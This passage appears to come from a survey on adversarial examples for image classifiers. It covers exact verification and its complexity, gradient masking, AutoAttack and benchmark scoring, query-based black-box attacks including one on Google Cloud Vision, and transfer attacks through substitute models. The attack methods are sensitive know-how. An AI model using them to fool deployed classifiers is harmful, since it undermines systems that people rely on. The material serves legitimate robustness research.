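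A better method replaces each ReLU with a straight line that lies on or above it. For a neuron input z between −2r and 2r, the line is (z + 2r)/2. When the two lines are added, b cancels and the sum is a + 2r, which is at most 3r. The score is then at least 2 − 3r, so the lower bound rises to 2/3.

The verifier finds the exact minimum by splitting the problem into cases. If both neurons are on, their outputs add up to 2a. If only one is on, the total is a + b or a − b, and if both are off, it is 0. The total never exceeds 2r, so the score is at least 2 − 2r, and the change (1, 0) brings the score to zero. The true minimum is therefore 1, and the attack's result was 20 per cent too large.

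A verifier can also find lower and upper bounds on the lowest score within a fixed radius. At r = 0.6, the straight lines guarantee a score of at least 0.2, and the change (0.6, 0) gives a score of 0.8, so the lowest score lies between the two. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) tightens both bounds in a single search. The search stops when the lower bound rises above zero, which proves the input safe; when the upper bound falls below zero, which means the search has found an adversarial example; or when the gap between the bounds is small enough. Its upper bounds on digits and CIFAR-10 images were markedly tighter than those from PGD.

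### Exact search and its limits

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues computed exact minima with Reluplex, a solver that takes a network written as linear equations and ReLU constraints. Given a distance, Reluplex either proves that no adversarial example exists within it or returns one. Carlini and colleagues started with a range from zero to the size of a perturbation that Carlini and Wagner's attack had found, and repeatedly halved the range by testing its midpoint. In the two-neuron example, the range starts at 0 to 1.2. Reluplex finds nothing within 0.6 or 0.9 but returns an adversarial example within 1.05, so three calls place the minimum between 0.9 and 1.05. Eleven calls narrow the range to less than 0.001, the precision Carlini and colleagues used. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019)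 calls this method the ground truth attack.

Mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers, can minimise the perturbation directly. It gives each ReLU a variable s that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on). If the neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output h has to satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u × s, h ≤ z − l × (1 − s).

These conditions force h to equal z when s = 1 and 0 when s = 0. If the solver lets s take fractional values, the upper limit on h becomes the straight line from the example, and the problem is easy to solve. The solver starts from this version, then fixes the s variables at 0 or 1 one at a time. It drops any branch whose lower bound is above the smallest perturbation found so far.

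This procedure is called branch and bound, and most specialised verifiers use some form of it. They first compute a range for each neuron's input, because only neurons whose range includes both positive and negative values need splitting. Seventy such neurons could produce 2⁷⁰ cases, about 10²¹. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes this exponential growth and how verifiers limit it by tightening the bounds after each split.

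Better programming can't remove this difficulty entirely. Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a budget is NP-complete for ReLU networks, because these networks can compute logical formulas. If an input of 1 means "true" and 0 means "false", then ReLU(t − p − q) is 1 when the condition "p or q or not t" fails and 0 when it holds. A network can add up one such neuron for each condition in a formula. If every input starts at 0.5 and the L-infinity budget is 0.5, an attacker can reach every combination of true and false. With extra neurons to rule out fractions, an adversarial example exists exactly when some combination satisfies the whole formula. Nobody knows a fast method for deciding whether such a combination exists for every formula.

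The theorem is about the worst case, so the problem may be much easier for a particular trained network. Anyone can check a successful attack by running the network once, but a proof that no attack exists may have to cover an enormous number of cases.

#### What size of network verifiers can handle

In 2017, Carlini and colleagues worked with a digit classifier that had about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden neurons. Six years later, Marro and Lombardi computed exact minima for networks with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters.

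Verifiers can handle larger networks when they only have to decide whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed budget. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of six convolutional networks trained for certifiable robustness. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won that year's competition, had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about these networks. It ran out of time on 5 per cent of all questions and on 14.3 per cent of those for the hardest network. For one CIFAR-10 network and a budget of 2/255, it certified 66.0 per cent of the test images and ran out of time on 6.6 per cent, so the true robust accuracy lies between 66.0 and 72.6 per cent.

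The competition also includes questions about VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of these questions allow changes to only one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values, and some may be beyond what any verifier can answer. Another benchmark uses two vision transformers, a newer type of image network, which its designers cut down to two or three layers to make verification more manageable.

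Under L0, a verifier has to cover every choice of pixels. *FocusBranch* (2026) verified 99.8 per cent of its test cases when the attacker could change three pixels and 98.8 per cent with four. Across budgets of three to six pixels, it verified 87.8 per cent, with a limit of half an hour per case for most networks.

Even a proof can be wrong if the program that produced it has an error. The verification competition VNN-COMP gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Some of its networks contain adversarial examples that are hard to find with PGD, which tests whether verifiers produce false proofs. Because of rounding, an input very close to the decision boundary can also be an adversarial example in one program but not in another that does the same arithmetic in a different order.

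### Attacks compared with exact minima

Carlini and colleagues used their exact minima to test Carlini and Wagner's attack. They took ten images of digits and targeted all nine wrong labels for each, which gave 90 cases. On an ordinary network under L-infinity, Reluplex finished 38 cases within its time limit. In those cases, the attack's perturbations averaged 0.042 and the exact minima averaged 0.038. Case by case, the exact minimum was smaller by an average of 11.6 per cent. On an adversarially trained network, Reluplex finished 81 cases, and the average difference was also 11.6 per cent. Under L1 on that network, it was 6.3 per cent.

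In many individual cases, the exact minimum distortion was 30 or 40 per cent smaller than the attack's result. In these cases, gradient descent had first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and ended in a worse local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues moved the starting point slightly towards the exact solution, the descent found it, but moving the starting point randomly helped little. An attacker doesn't know the right direction in advance, so restarting from random points is only a partial remedy.

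These averages leave out the cases that Reluplex could not finish, and on the ordinary network those cases seem to differ from the rest. The attack's average perturbation over all 90 cases was 0.063, which is 50% larger than its average over the 38 finished cases. Nobody knows how far the attack's perturbations were from the minimum in the other 52.

Marro and Lombardi ran a much larger comparison, with about 2,250 images each from the digits and CIFAR-10. For each dataset they trained three network designs in three ways, two of them adversarial. They attacked each image with six standard methods and with random noise, and kept the smallest perturbation that any of the seven found. They then compared it with the exact L-infinity minimum, which they computed with MIPVerify, a mixed-integer program. The perturbation from the attacks was on average 4.1 per cent larger than the minimum on digits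 and 2.2 per cent larger on CIFAR-10. For 98 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images, the difference was less than 1/255, which is one step in pixel value in an ordinary image file.

The error was also regular enough for a user to correct most of it, since a straight line fitted to the attacks' distances predicted the exact ones almost perfectly (R² above 0.99). Faster settings made little difference to the attacks' accuracy. With them, the attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer and overestimated the minimum distance by 4.7 and 2.0 per cent. The full experiment with stronger settings and MIPVerify took about 45,000 core-hours, including test runs.

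The gap may be smaller than in the 2017 test because, with seven attacks, one can find a close adversarial example where another fails, and because any wrong label counted as a success. The comparison again leaves out the hardest cases, since MIPVerify did not prove an optimum for 12 per cent of the digits and 16 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images. The networks were small and not very accurate. Those with ordinary training classified only 48 to 56 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

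Exact minima can also settle whether a defence works. In the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both of Carlini and colleagues' networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can change that result for those cases. In 7 of the 35, however, the minimum became smaller, by an average of 12.8 per cent.

### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

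Most defences protect networks too large for such a test, so their designers have to rely on attacks. Attacks mislead them when a defence hides the gradients that the attacks follow but leaves the adversarial examples in place, a problem known as gradient masking.

An attack can fail even when the true minimum has barely changed. For the linear classifier f(x) = 3a + 4b − 2, the smallest L-infinity change that moves the point (1, 1) to the boundary is 0.71. If a defender rounds both inputs to the nearest 0.1 before classifying them, the gradient becomes zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change to an input affects the score only where the rounding jumps. PGD then has no direction to follow and fails at every budget. But the smallest change that causes an error has risen only to about 0.75, because inputs just under 0.25 round to 0.2. The attacker can find this change if she leaves out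 the rounding when she computes the gradient.

The defended model looks perfectly robust to PGD but is hardly more robust than before. Defensive distillation had the same fault because its gradients rounded to zero. According to Carlini and colleagues, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that seven defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, were vulnerable. "Obfuscated gradients" is another name for masking.

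Marro and Lombardi offer a theoretical reason why defences fail so often. An attacker needs one perturbation that works, while a defender must find network parameters for which no perturbation works. They prove that the defender's problem, even for a single input, belongs to a complexity class that most theorists believe is strictly harder than the attacker's. Like the earlier theorem, this is a worst-case result, so it does not show that any particular defence must fail.

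Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 in response to weak testing. It runs a fixed sequence of four attacks with no settings to choose, so a defender can't make a model look strong by tuning the attack badly. The first two are versions of APGD, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other using a loss that divides the correct class's lead by the spread among the top logits. This second loss stays the same when all logits are multiplied by a hundred, which is roughly what defensive distillation did. The third attack searches for the nearest decision boundary. The fourth, Square, uses only the model's outputs, so hiding the gradients does not stop it.

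AutoAttack became the standard test, and the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank models. Its result is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The computation it needs depends on the model, because it stops attacking an image once one attack succeeds. In L-infinity tests by Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack used 192 passes per image on a model with no robustness and 6,691 on one that still classified 67.8 per cent of the test images correctly under attack.

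### Scoring attacks against the best of a pool

Without exact minima, researchers can still compare attacks with one another. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises AttackBench, a benchmark that ran 102 attacks on nine networks and gave each attack the same limit on forward and backward passes. AttackBench records the size of the smallest successful perturbation that each attack finds for each image. It uses these sizes to plot a robustness-perturbation curve, which shows the network's robust accuracy at every perturbation budget. A stronger attack gives a lower curve. The lowest curve, called the attack frontier, uses the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image.

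An attack's optimality index measures how close its curve comes to the frontier. In the form that Scionis and colleagues use, it is

(A₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (A₀ − area under the frontier).

Both areas run from zero to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy, and A₀ is the area if no attack ever succeeded. Suppose a model classifies four images correctly and two attacks find these distances:

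| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Area up to 0.4 | 0.275 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Optimality index | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1 |

Here A₀ is 0.4, so attack A scores (0.4 − 0.275) / (0.4 − 0.25) = 0.83. Running both attacks and keeping the better result for each image scores 1.

On AttackBench, sigma-zero, DDN, APGD and PDPGD consistently came close to the frontier. The code mattered as much as the algorithm. On CIFAR-10, APGD had an index of 90.9 per cent in one software library and 26 per cent in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute the gap to details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A developer using the second library could mistake a weak model for a strong one, even if the model had no masking.

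#### Adversarial Frontiers

AttackBench scores attacks one at a time, but attack B in the table has a lower score and is still useful because it does better on image 3. Scionis and colleagues therefore scored combinations of attacks. They used 30 models with published defences, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, and 1,000 images for each. Their pool held seven minimum-norm attacks. All seven could target each of the nine most likely wrong classes, and most could also restart from random points. They recorded the best distance after every ten passes, up to 1,000 passes per run. Their greedy procedure then used the records for 17 of the models to divide 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image among the attacks.

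The division carried over to the 13 models held out of the selection, whose average index was within 0.4 percentage points of the first 17 models' average. With 12,000 passes, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack's index on all 13 of these models under L1, on 12 under L2 and on 10 under L-infinity. Under L2, 4,000 passes were enough to match or beat it on 12 models.

The margins were often small. Under L-infinity, the combinations' average index was 99.3 per cent with 4,000 passes and 99.6 per cent with 12,000. The largest gap was under L2 on one ImageNet model, where AutoAttack scored 93.7 per cent and the 12,000-pass combination scored 98.4 per cent. AutoAttack tests a single budget and gives no curve. Scionis and colleagues therefore ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines, so AutoAttack's index depends partly on that approximation.

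At the budget for which AutoAttack normally reports results, the picture is more mixed.

| Norm | Whole curve: matched or beat AutoAttack | AutoAttack's usual budget: matched or beat it | Average lead at that budget, in points of robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 |
| L-infinity | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | −0.2 |

A developer who wants only the robust accuracy at 8/255 under L-infinity, the usual CIFAR-10 test, therefore has little reason to give up AutoAttack, which also needed fewer passes for this test. The combinations are more useful for measuring robust accuracy across a range of perturbation sizes, and they cover L0, which AutoAttack does not.

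Scionis and colleagues also ranked the defences by the area under their curves. The model that came first on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, the norm used in its training, ranked in the bottom half under each of the other three norms. The researchers also suggest a way to save passes when comparing a new defence with an old one. If the new model's curve after 4,000 passes is already below the old model's curve after 12,000, the developer can reject the new model, because more passes can only lower its curve further. This is sound if the old curve is accurate, but that curve is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack could lower it below the new one.

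The frontier has the same weakness, because the smallest of several upper bounds is still an upper bound. A perfect index means only that no other attack in the pool did better. If a third attack in the four-image example succeeded on image 2 with a perturbation of 0.1, attack A's index would drop from 0.83 to 0.71, even though A's own results were the same. If every true minimum were half the distance in the table, the index would not change.

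Adding attacks helps most when they fail on different images. All the attacks in this pool follow gradients, so a model that masks its gradients could defeat them all, and Scionis and colleagues warn that their method does not assess such models faithfully. AutoAttack has some protection because one of its attacks, Square, does not use gradients. Marro and Lombardi's results make it plausible that a varied pool comes within a few per cent of the minimum, but their largest networks had about 80,000 parameters. Two of the 30 models here are ResNet-18s, a standard design with about 11 million parameters, and nobody appears to have computed exact minima for a network of that size.

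## Searching when only the model's answers are visible

An attacker who sees a model's scores can estimate its gradient and use the estimate in any of the white-box attacks above.

### Estimating every slope

To estimate the slope of the loss in one input value, the attacker can raise that value by a small amount h, lower it by h, and compare the results:

slope ≈ (loss(x + heᵢ) − loss(x − heᵢ)) / 2h,

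where eᵢ is 1 for value i and 0 for every other value. The one-sided estimate described earlier compares x + heᵢ with x itself. The two-sided estimate is more accurate because the curvature of the loss adds the same amount on both sides and cancels in the subtraction. In the circle example, the score a² + b² − 1 has a slope of 4 in a at the point (2, 0). With h = 0.1, the one-sided estimate is (3.41 − 3) / 0.1 = 4.1 and the two-sided estimate is (3.41 − 2.61) / 0.2 = 4.

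A two-sided estimate is more accurate than a one-sided estimate but takes about twice as many queries. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so one full two-sided estimate takes 301,056 queries. At this rate, an attack of 100 steps would take about 30 million queries.

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of these queries. The name stands for zeroth order optimization, which uses a function's values but not its gradient. Its largest target was Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier that takes images of 299 by 299 pixels. Estimating the slope for every value in such an image would take 536,406 queries. ZOO instead picks 128 values at random, estimates their slopes with 256 queries, changes those values together, and then picks another batch.

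ZOO minimises the same sum as Carlini and Wagner's attack. The attacker can't see the logits used in the margin loss, so ZOO replaces them with the logarithms of the probabilities. This barely changes the loss if the model doesn't round the probabilities too coarsely, because the difference between the logarithms of two softmax probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

ZOO also reduces the number of values to search from 268,203 to 3,072, by looking for a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarging it to the size of the image. This smaller space may contain no adversarial example, so the attack moves to a finer grid when progress slows, and then samples most often from the regions that have changed most. Chen and colleagues report results as good as those of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. But *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) reports that an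 attack of this kind on an ImageNet classifier still took hundreds of thousands of queries.

### Random directions

An attack can succeed without most of the information in a full gradient estimate. Ilyas and colleagues ran the fast gradient sign method on ImageNet images with a budget of 0.05, but used the gradient's true sign for only a random 20 per cent of the values and random signs for the rest. The attack still fooled the classifier on more than 60 per cent of the images. In a linear model, the random signs would mostly cancel, leaving about a fifth of the full effect. An attack using the exact gradient would therefore probably have needed a budget of only about 0.01 to fool the classifier on those images.

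*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) estimates the gradient by changing all the input values at once in random directions. Its method, natural evolution strategies (NES), draws a list of random numbers u, one for each input value, and queries the model at x + σu and x − σu, where x is the input and σ is small. The difference between the two scores, divided by 2σ, approximates the slope along u. The attack multiplies u by this slope, averages the results over several random directions, and uses the average as the gradient in projected gradient descent (PGD).

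The two-input classifier f(x) = 3a + 4b − 2 shows why this works. Along u = (1, 1) the slope is 7, and multiplying u by the slope gives the estimate (7, 7). Along u = (1, −1) the slope is −1, which gives (−1, 1). The average of the two estimates is (3, 4), the exact gradient. The estimate (−1, 1) has the wrong sign for a, but a small step along it still raises the score. For any u, a small step along the estimate never lowers the score, because the change is proportional to the square of the slope along u.

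With many input values and few directions, the estimate is very rough. If there are k directions and n input values, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(k/n). For Inception-v3 and 25 directions, which take 50 queries, this is about 0.01. A small step along the estimate changes the score about 1 per cent as much as a step of the same length along the gradient. But a full two-sided estimate takes more than 10,000 times as many queries, so the attacker can take thousands of rough steps with the queries needed for one exact step.

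Ilyas and colleagues tested NES on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a random target label for each and an L-infinity budget of 0.05. It succeeded on 99.2 per cent of them with a median of 11,550 queries, less than a fortieth of the number needed for one full gradient estimate.

#### Incomplete scores and the Google Cloud Vision test

Many services return scores for only a few top labels, so the attacker has no score to raise if the target label is not among them. Ilyas and colleagues therefore start with an image that already belongs to the target class. Their attack gradually moves this image towards the original, and between these moves uses NES to raise the target's score so that its label stays on the list. When the model returned only the top label and its score, the attack succeeded on 93.6 per cent of the images, with a median of 49,624 queries.

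They also tried the attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. The service returned lists of varying length, with scores that seemed to be neither probabilities nor logits. Starting from a photograph of a dog, the attack produced an image that looked like skiers but had "Dog" as its top label, with a score of 91 per cent. "Snow" and "Winter" were still on the list. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) dates the test to December 2017 and estimates that this example took about 20,000 queries. The test showed that the attack was possible on a commercial service of the time, but it used a single image, so it gave no success rate. It also allowed an L-infinity change of 0.1, twice the limit in the ImageNet test.

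### Using what the attacker already knows

NES estimates each gradient without using any prior information about it. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues proved that NES is close to the best possible method under that condition, because its estimate nearly matches that of least squares, the standard way to fit unknown values to measurements. An attacker who wants to use fewer queries has to know something about the gradient in advance.

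Two properties of the gradient are useful to the attack. The gradient changes little from one step to the next, with a typical cosine of about 0.9 between successive gradients. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar slopes, so the attack can divide the image into square tiles and estimate one slope per tile and colour. Tiles of 10 by 10 pixels, for example, would reduce the number of unknown slopes by a factor of 100.

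One attack keeps a running guess v at the gradient of the loss. In each round it picks a random direction u and tests two small moves of the image, one along v plus a little of u and one along v minus a little of u. If the loss rises more for the first move, the attack shifts v towards u, and otherwise away from it. It then moves the image along v and carries v into the next round. Each round takes two queries. The method comes from bandit optimisation, the study of repeated choices in which a player learns only the result of the option she chose.

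The untargeted tests on Inception-v3 allowed 10,000 queries per image.

| Attack | L-infinity: failures | L-infinity: average queries | L2: failures | L2: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| Bandits, guess carried between steps | 11.6% | 1,781 | 30.4% | 2,690 |
| Bandits, with tiles as well | 4.6% | 1,117 | 15.5% | 1,858 |

The averages cover only successful attacks, which hides part of the gain. Under L-infinity, carrying the guess between steps seems to increase the number of queries slightly, but only because the attack also succeeds on harder images. On the images that NES could fool, the attack that carries the guess averaged 1,214 queries under L-infinity. Adding tiles reduced the averages on those images to 703 under L-infinity and 999 under L2.

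### Random search without a gradient

An attacker can also make random changes without using the gradient and keep any that help the attack. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) add or subtract one pattern at a time, chosen at random from a fixed set of patterns at right angles to one another. Their program takes fewer than 20 lines of code.

Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2019, chooses its changes to suit image networks. *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021) describes the L-infinity version, which starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, in which each colour value is either ε above or ε below the original. The attack then picks a square at a random position, sets the change in each of its three colours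 to ε or −ε, and queries the model. It keeps the square if the correct class's lead has shrunk and discards it otherwise.

Each of these choices saves queries. In the linear example, the best L-infinity perturbation moved every value by the full budget and only the signs mattered, so Square Attack searches only over signs. Squares also have a strong effect on convolutional networks, which process an image in small patches.

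The squares shrink during the attack. On a CIFAR-10 image of 32 by 32 pixels, the default first square covers 30 per cent of the image, or about 307 pixels. The attack halves this area eight times. With a budget of 5,000 queries, it does so after 5, 25, 100, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 queries, by which time a square covers about one pixel. Yatsura and colleagues found that results depend heavily on such hand-made schedules, and trained a controller to replace them.

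*Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) collects published results for 20 black-box attacks. One of them, Square Attack, succeeded on 99.7 per cent of images against Inception-v3 with a budget of 0.05, using an average of 197 queries. Against ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, it succeeded on all images with an average of 73 queries.

### Finding the boundary from labels

When the model returns only a label, small changes to an image are informative only near the decision boundary, where they can change the label. Ilyas and colleagues used this to build a substitute for the missing score. They start from a picture of the target class, make 50 slightly noisy copies of the current image, and count how many still receive the target label. The count falls as the image approaches the boundary, so NES can use it as a score. But each score now takes 50 queries, and the median number of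 queries per attack rose to 2.7 million, roughly 50 times the median when the top label's score was available. The label-only attack succeeded on 90 per cent of 100 images.

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2017, needs no score. It starts from a wrongly classified image, then alternates between a small random sideways step, which keeps it about the same distance from the original image, and a small step straight towards the original. It keeps a step only if the label is still wrong, so it moves along the decision boundary and gradually gets closer to the original. A rejected step reveals little about which step to try next. According to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), the attack needed more than 100,000 queries to find minimal perturbations reliably on ImageNet.

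#### HopSkipJump step by step

HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), uses the labels to work out which way the boundary faces. In the circle example, the original input is (2, 0), every point inside the circle has the wrong label, and the nearest boundary point is 1 away. Suppose the attack starts from (0, 0.8), which is inside. (With a real image, the attacker can add random noise until the label changes, or start from a picture of the target class.)

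| Stage | Point | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0.8) | 2.15 |
| First bisection | (0.898, 0.441) | 1.19 |
| Step into the wrong class | (0.058, −0.399) | 1.98 |
| Second bisection | (0.978, −0.210) | 1.04 |

The attack first bisects the line between the original and the starting point to find the boundary. Ten queries narrow the gap from 2.15 to about 0.002.

The attack then tries short moves in several directions from the boundary point. It adds up the directions that give the wrong label and subtracts those that give the original one. In the example, moving 0.1 left or down gives the wrong label, while moving 0.1 right or up gives the original label. The sum points diagonally down and to the left, 19 degrees from the direction that leads most directly into the circle. The real attack uses random directions. It also subtracts the average result from each result,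 which reduces the error when most moves give the same label.

Next, the attack takes a long step in the estimated direction. In round t, the step length starts at the current distance from the original divided by √t, and the attack halves it until the new point has the wrong label. The new point is further from the original, but the line between them crosses the boundary closer to the original than before. The second bisection finds that crossing at a distance of 1.04. With an exact direction, the distance would have been 1.001.

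#### Why these attacks resemble a minimum-norm search

NES, bandits and Square Attack need a perturbation budget in advance and look for any error within it. ZOO tries to keep the perturbation small, but it needs the model's scores and a constant c to balance perturbation size against error. HopSkipJump needs neither a budget nor a constant. Once it has a misclassified starting point, it always has a working adversarial example, and it uses all later queries to find one closer to the original input. Its bisection serves the same purpose as the changing radius in FMN.

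HopSkipJump also continues along the boundary, which DeepFool does not. If the line from the original input to the current point isn't perpendicular to the boundary, an accurate step moves the point sideways, and the next bisection usually brings it closer to the original. The point stays where it is only when the line is perpendicular to the boundary. This must be true at the nearest boundary point, but it can also be true at more distant ones, so HopSkipJump may end in a local minimum that depends on where it started.

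RayS (Chen and Gu, 2020) is a simpler search for L-infinity perturbations. Like Square Attack, it considers only perturbations that move every value by the same amount, up or down. It flips the signs for a block of values and makes one query to check whether the new pattern still causes an error at the current size. If it does, RayS uses binary search to find a smaller size that works; otherwise it undoes the flip. The first block is the whole image, and later blocks are halves, quarters and so on.

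### How many queries for how small a change

The results that Mahmood and Rathbun collected allow a rough comparison. These are for untargeted attacks on Inception-v3.

| Attack | What it sees | Largest change allowed | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | scores | L-infinity, 0.05 | 99.7% | 197 |
| RayS | label | L-infinity, 0.05 | 98.9% | 748 |
| HopSkipJump | label | L-infinity, 0.05 | 23.7% | 652 |
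| Square | scores | L2, 5 | 92.2% | 1,100 |

Hiding the scores therefore increases the number of queries an attack needs but does not prevent it. RayS needed about four times as many queries as Square Attack on this network and eight times as many on ResNet-50.

HopSkipJump's low success rate was reported in the paper that introduced RayS, a competing attack. In the same paper, HopSkipJump did almost as well as RayS on CIFAR-10, succeeding 99.7 per cent of the time with an average of 1,022 queries. The number of input values may explain much of the difference between the two results. An Inception-v3 image has 87 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same number of labels gives a much worse estimate of the boundary's direction. Later attacks such as QEBA estimate the direction in a smaller space, for example one containing only smooth patterns.

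Mahmood and Rathbun did not rerun any attacks, and they warn against comparing success rates directly because papers define success differently. Success may require a wrong label, staying within a limit on queries, staying within a limit on the size of the change, or some combination of these. In their survey, ZO-ADMM has a success rate close to 100 per cent on Inception-v3 under L2, higher than Square Attack's 92.2 per cent, but its figure counts a wrong label as a success whatever the size of the change. Results can differ even for the same attack, network and limit. QEBA's success rate with 10,000 queries was 74 per cent in its own paper and 82 per cent in a later paper by some of the same researchers.

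Units can also be misleading. The survey lists the limit in those QEBA tests as an L2 distance of 0.001, but the figure is probably a mean squared error, the measure QEBA's paper uses for its results. An L2 distance of 0.001 would be far smaller than the perturbations that white-box attacks find, whereas a mean squared error of 0.001 would be an L2 distance of about 12 for a 224 by 224 image. HopSkipJump needed 20,000 queries to reach an 84 per cent success rate at this limit.

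With fewer queries, the changes are larger. SurFree, which avoids estimating the boundary's direction, succeeded on 90 per cent of images within 500 queries when allowed an L2 distance of up to 30. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, that distance would change every pixel value by about 20 on a scale of 0 to 255. HopSkipJump succeeded on 56 per cent under the same conditions. GeoDA, which treats the boundary as flat near the image, reached a median L2 distance of 8.16 on ResNet-50 after 1,000 queries. Carlini and Wagner's average for untargeted attacks on ImageNet was 0.32, about 25 times smaller. The ratio is only approximate because the networks differ and the papers may scale pixel values differently. Still, label-only attacks with this many queries seem to make changes far larger than the smallest possible.

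More recent work gives a similar range of query counts. *Rewriting the Budget* reports that attacks developed since the original Boundary Attack need one to three orders of magnitude fewer queries, which implies somewhere between 100 and 10,000. It compares attacks by how many queries they need to reach a median L2 distance of 10, and adapts them to cases in which some queries cost more than others. *GuidedRay* (2026) works on targeted attacks, in which the attacker must find a direction that leads to one particular class.

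*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) shrinks the search space further by using a neural network to compress the image into a much shorter list of numbers. The attack searches for the boundary by changing those numbers, and a second network turns the result back into an image. Having fewer directions to search saves queries, but part of the saving comes from minimising the change to the compressed numbers, which need not give the smallest change to the pixels.

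## Attacking a hidden model through substitute models

Every attack in the previous section requires querying the target model for each new image. An attacker can avoid this by computing the perturbation on her own substitute model and relying on it to transfer to the target.

Suppose the hidden target is the linear classifier f(x) = 3a + 4b − 2, and the attacker's substitute has the weights (5, 1). The best L2 perturbation for the substitute moves the input in the direction (−5, −1). This lowers the target's score by 3.73 per unit of distance, while the best direction would lower it by 5. Starting from (1, 1), she therefore has to move the input a distance of 1.34 to reach the target's boundary, instead of 1. For a linear target, the distance always grows by a factor of 1/cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients.

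Under L-infinity, only the signs of the weights matter, so the perturbation transfers with no loss because all the weights here are positive. Not every sign has to match, so a substitute can be useful without being a close copy. Ilyas and colleagues fooled an ImageNet classifier on most images using partly random signs that were right only about 60 per cent of the time.

Minimum-norm attacks transfer poorly because they stop just past the substitute's decision boundary, and the target's boundary is usually somewhere else. The attacks below instead set a limit on the perturbation's size and use most of it.

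### Why perturbations transfer

One account of transfer is geometric. According to the review of earlier work in *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), Tramèr and colleagues found that different models share many of the directions in which a small change causes an error, and that these directions lie close to the gradient. Another study in the review found that the decision boundaries of different models align well. These findings describe what has to be true for transfer to work, but they don't explain why separately trained models end up with similar boundaries.

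Perturbations may transfer between models because the models were trained on similar data. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that perturbations often transfer to a network with a different design, trained on separately collected data of the same kind, so the models do not need to share training examples. The review also cites a theoretical result in which the guaranteed amount of transfer depends on how similar the models' data and gradients are. *MAA* (2025) reports a failure that fits this explanation. Its perturbations had little effect on two large vision-language models, MiniGPT-4 and Llama 3.2, which the paper attributes to differences in architecture, training data and training method, though it did not test these causes separately.

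A third account is that models trained on similar images rely on the same features, including patterns that people overlook. A perturbation that adds such a pattern for "cat" would then fool all of them. The evidence for this account is weaker. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, made perturbations using increasing numbers of substitute models and found that the perturbations looked more and more like the target object. We would expect this if the models shared features, but the resemblance was judged by eye.

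The accounts are compatible, since similar data could produce similar features, which could produce similar decision boundaries. Demontis and colleagues also linked transfer to the target model's inherent vulnerability and the substitute model's complexity.

### Learning a substitute from the target's labels

An attacker without suitable training data can get the target to label some for her. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this with a service that returned only labels. Their procedure starts with about 100 images, queries the target for their labels and trains a substitute on them. It then adds a new image for each old one:

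new image = x + λ × sign(gradient of the substitute's output for the label the target gave).

With λ = 0.1, every pixel moves by a tenth of its range in the direction the substitute is sensitive to. The attacker queries the target to label the new images, retrains the substitute and repeats. Each round doubles the training set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. Papernot and colleagues also tried random noise as training images, but the substitutes learned nothing useful from it.

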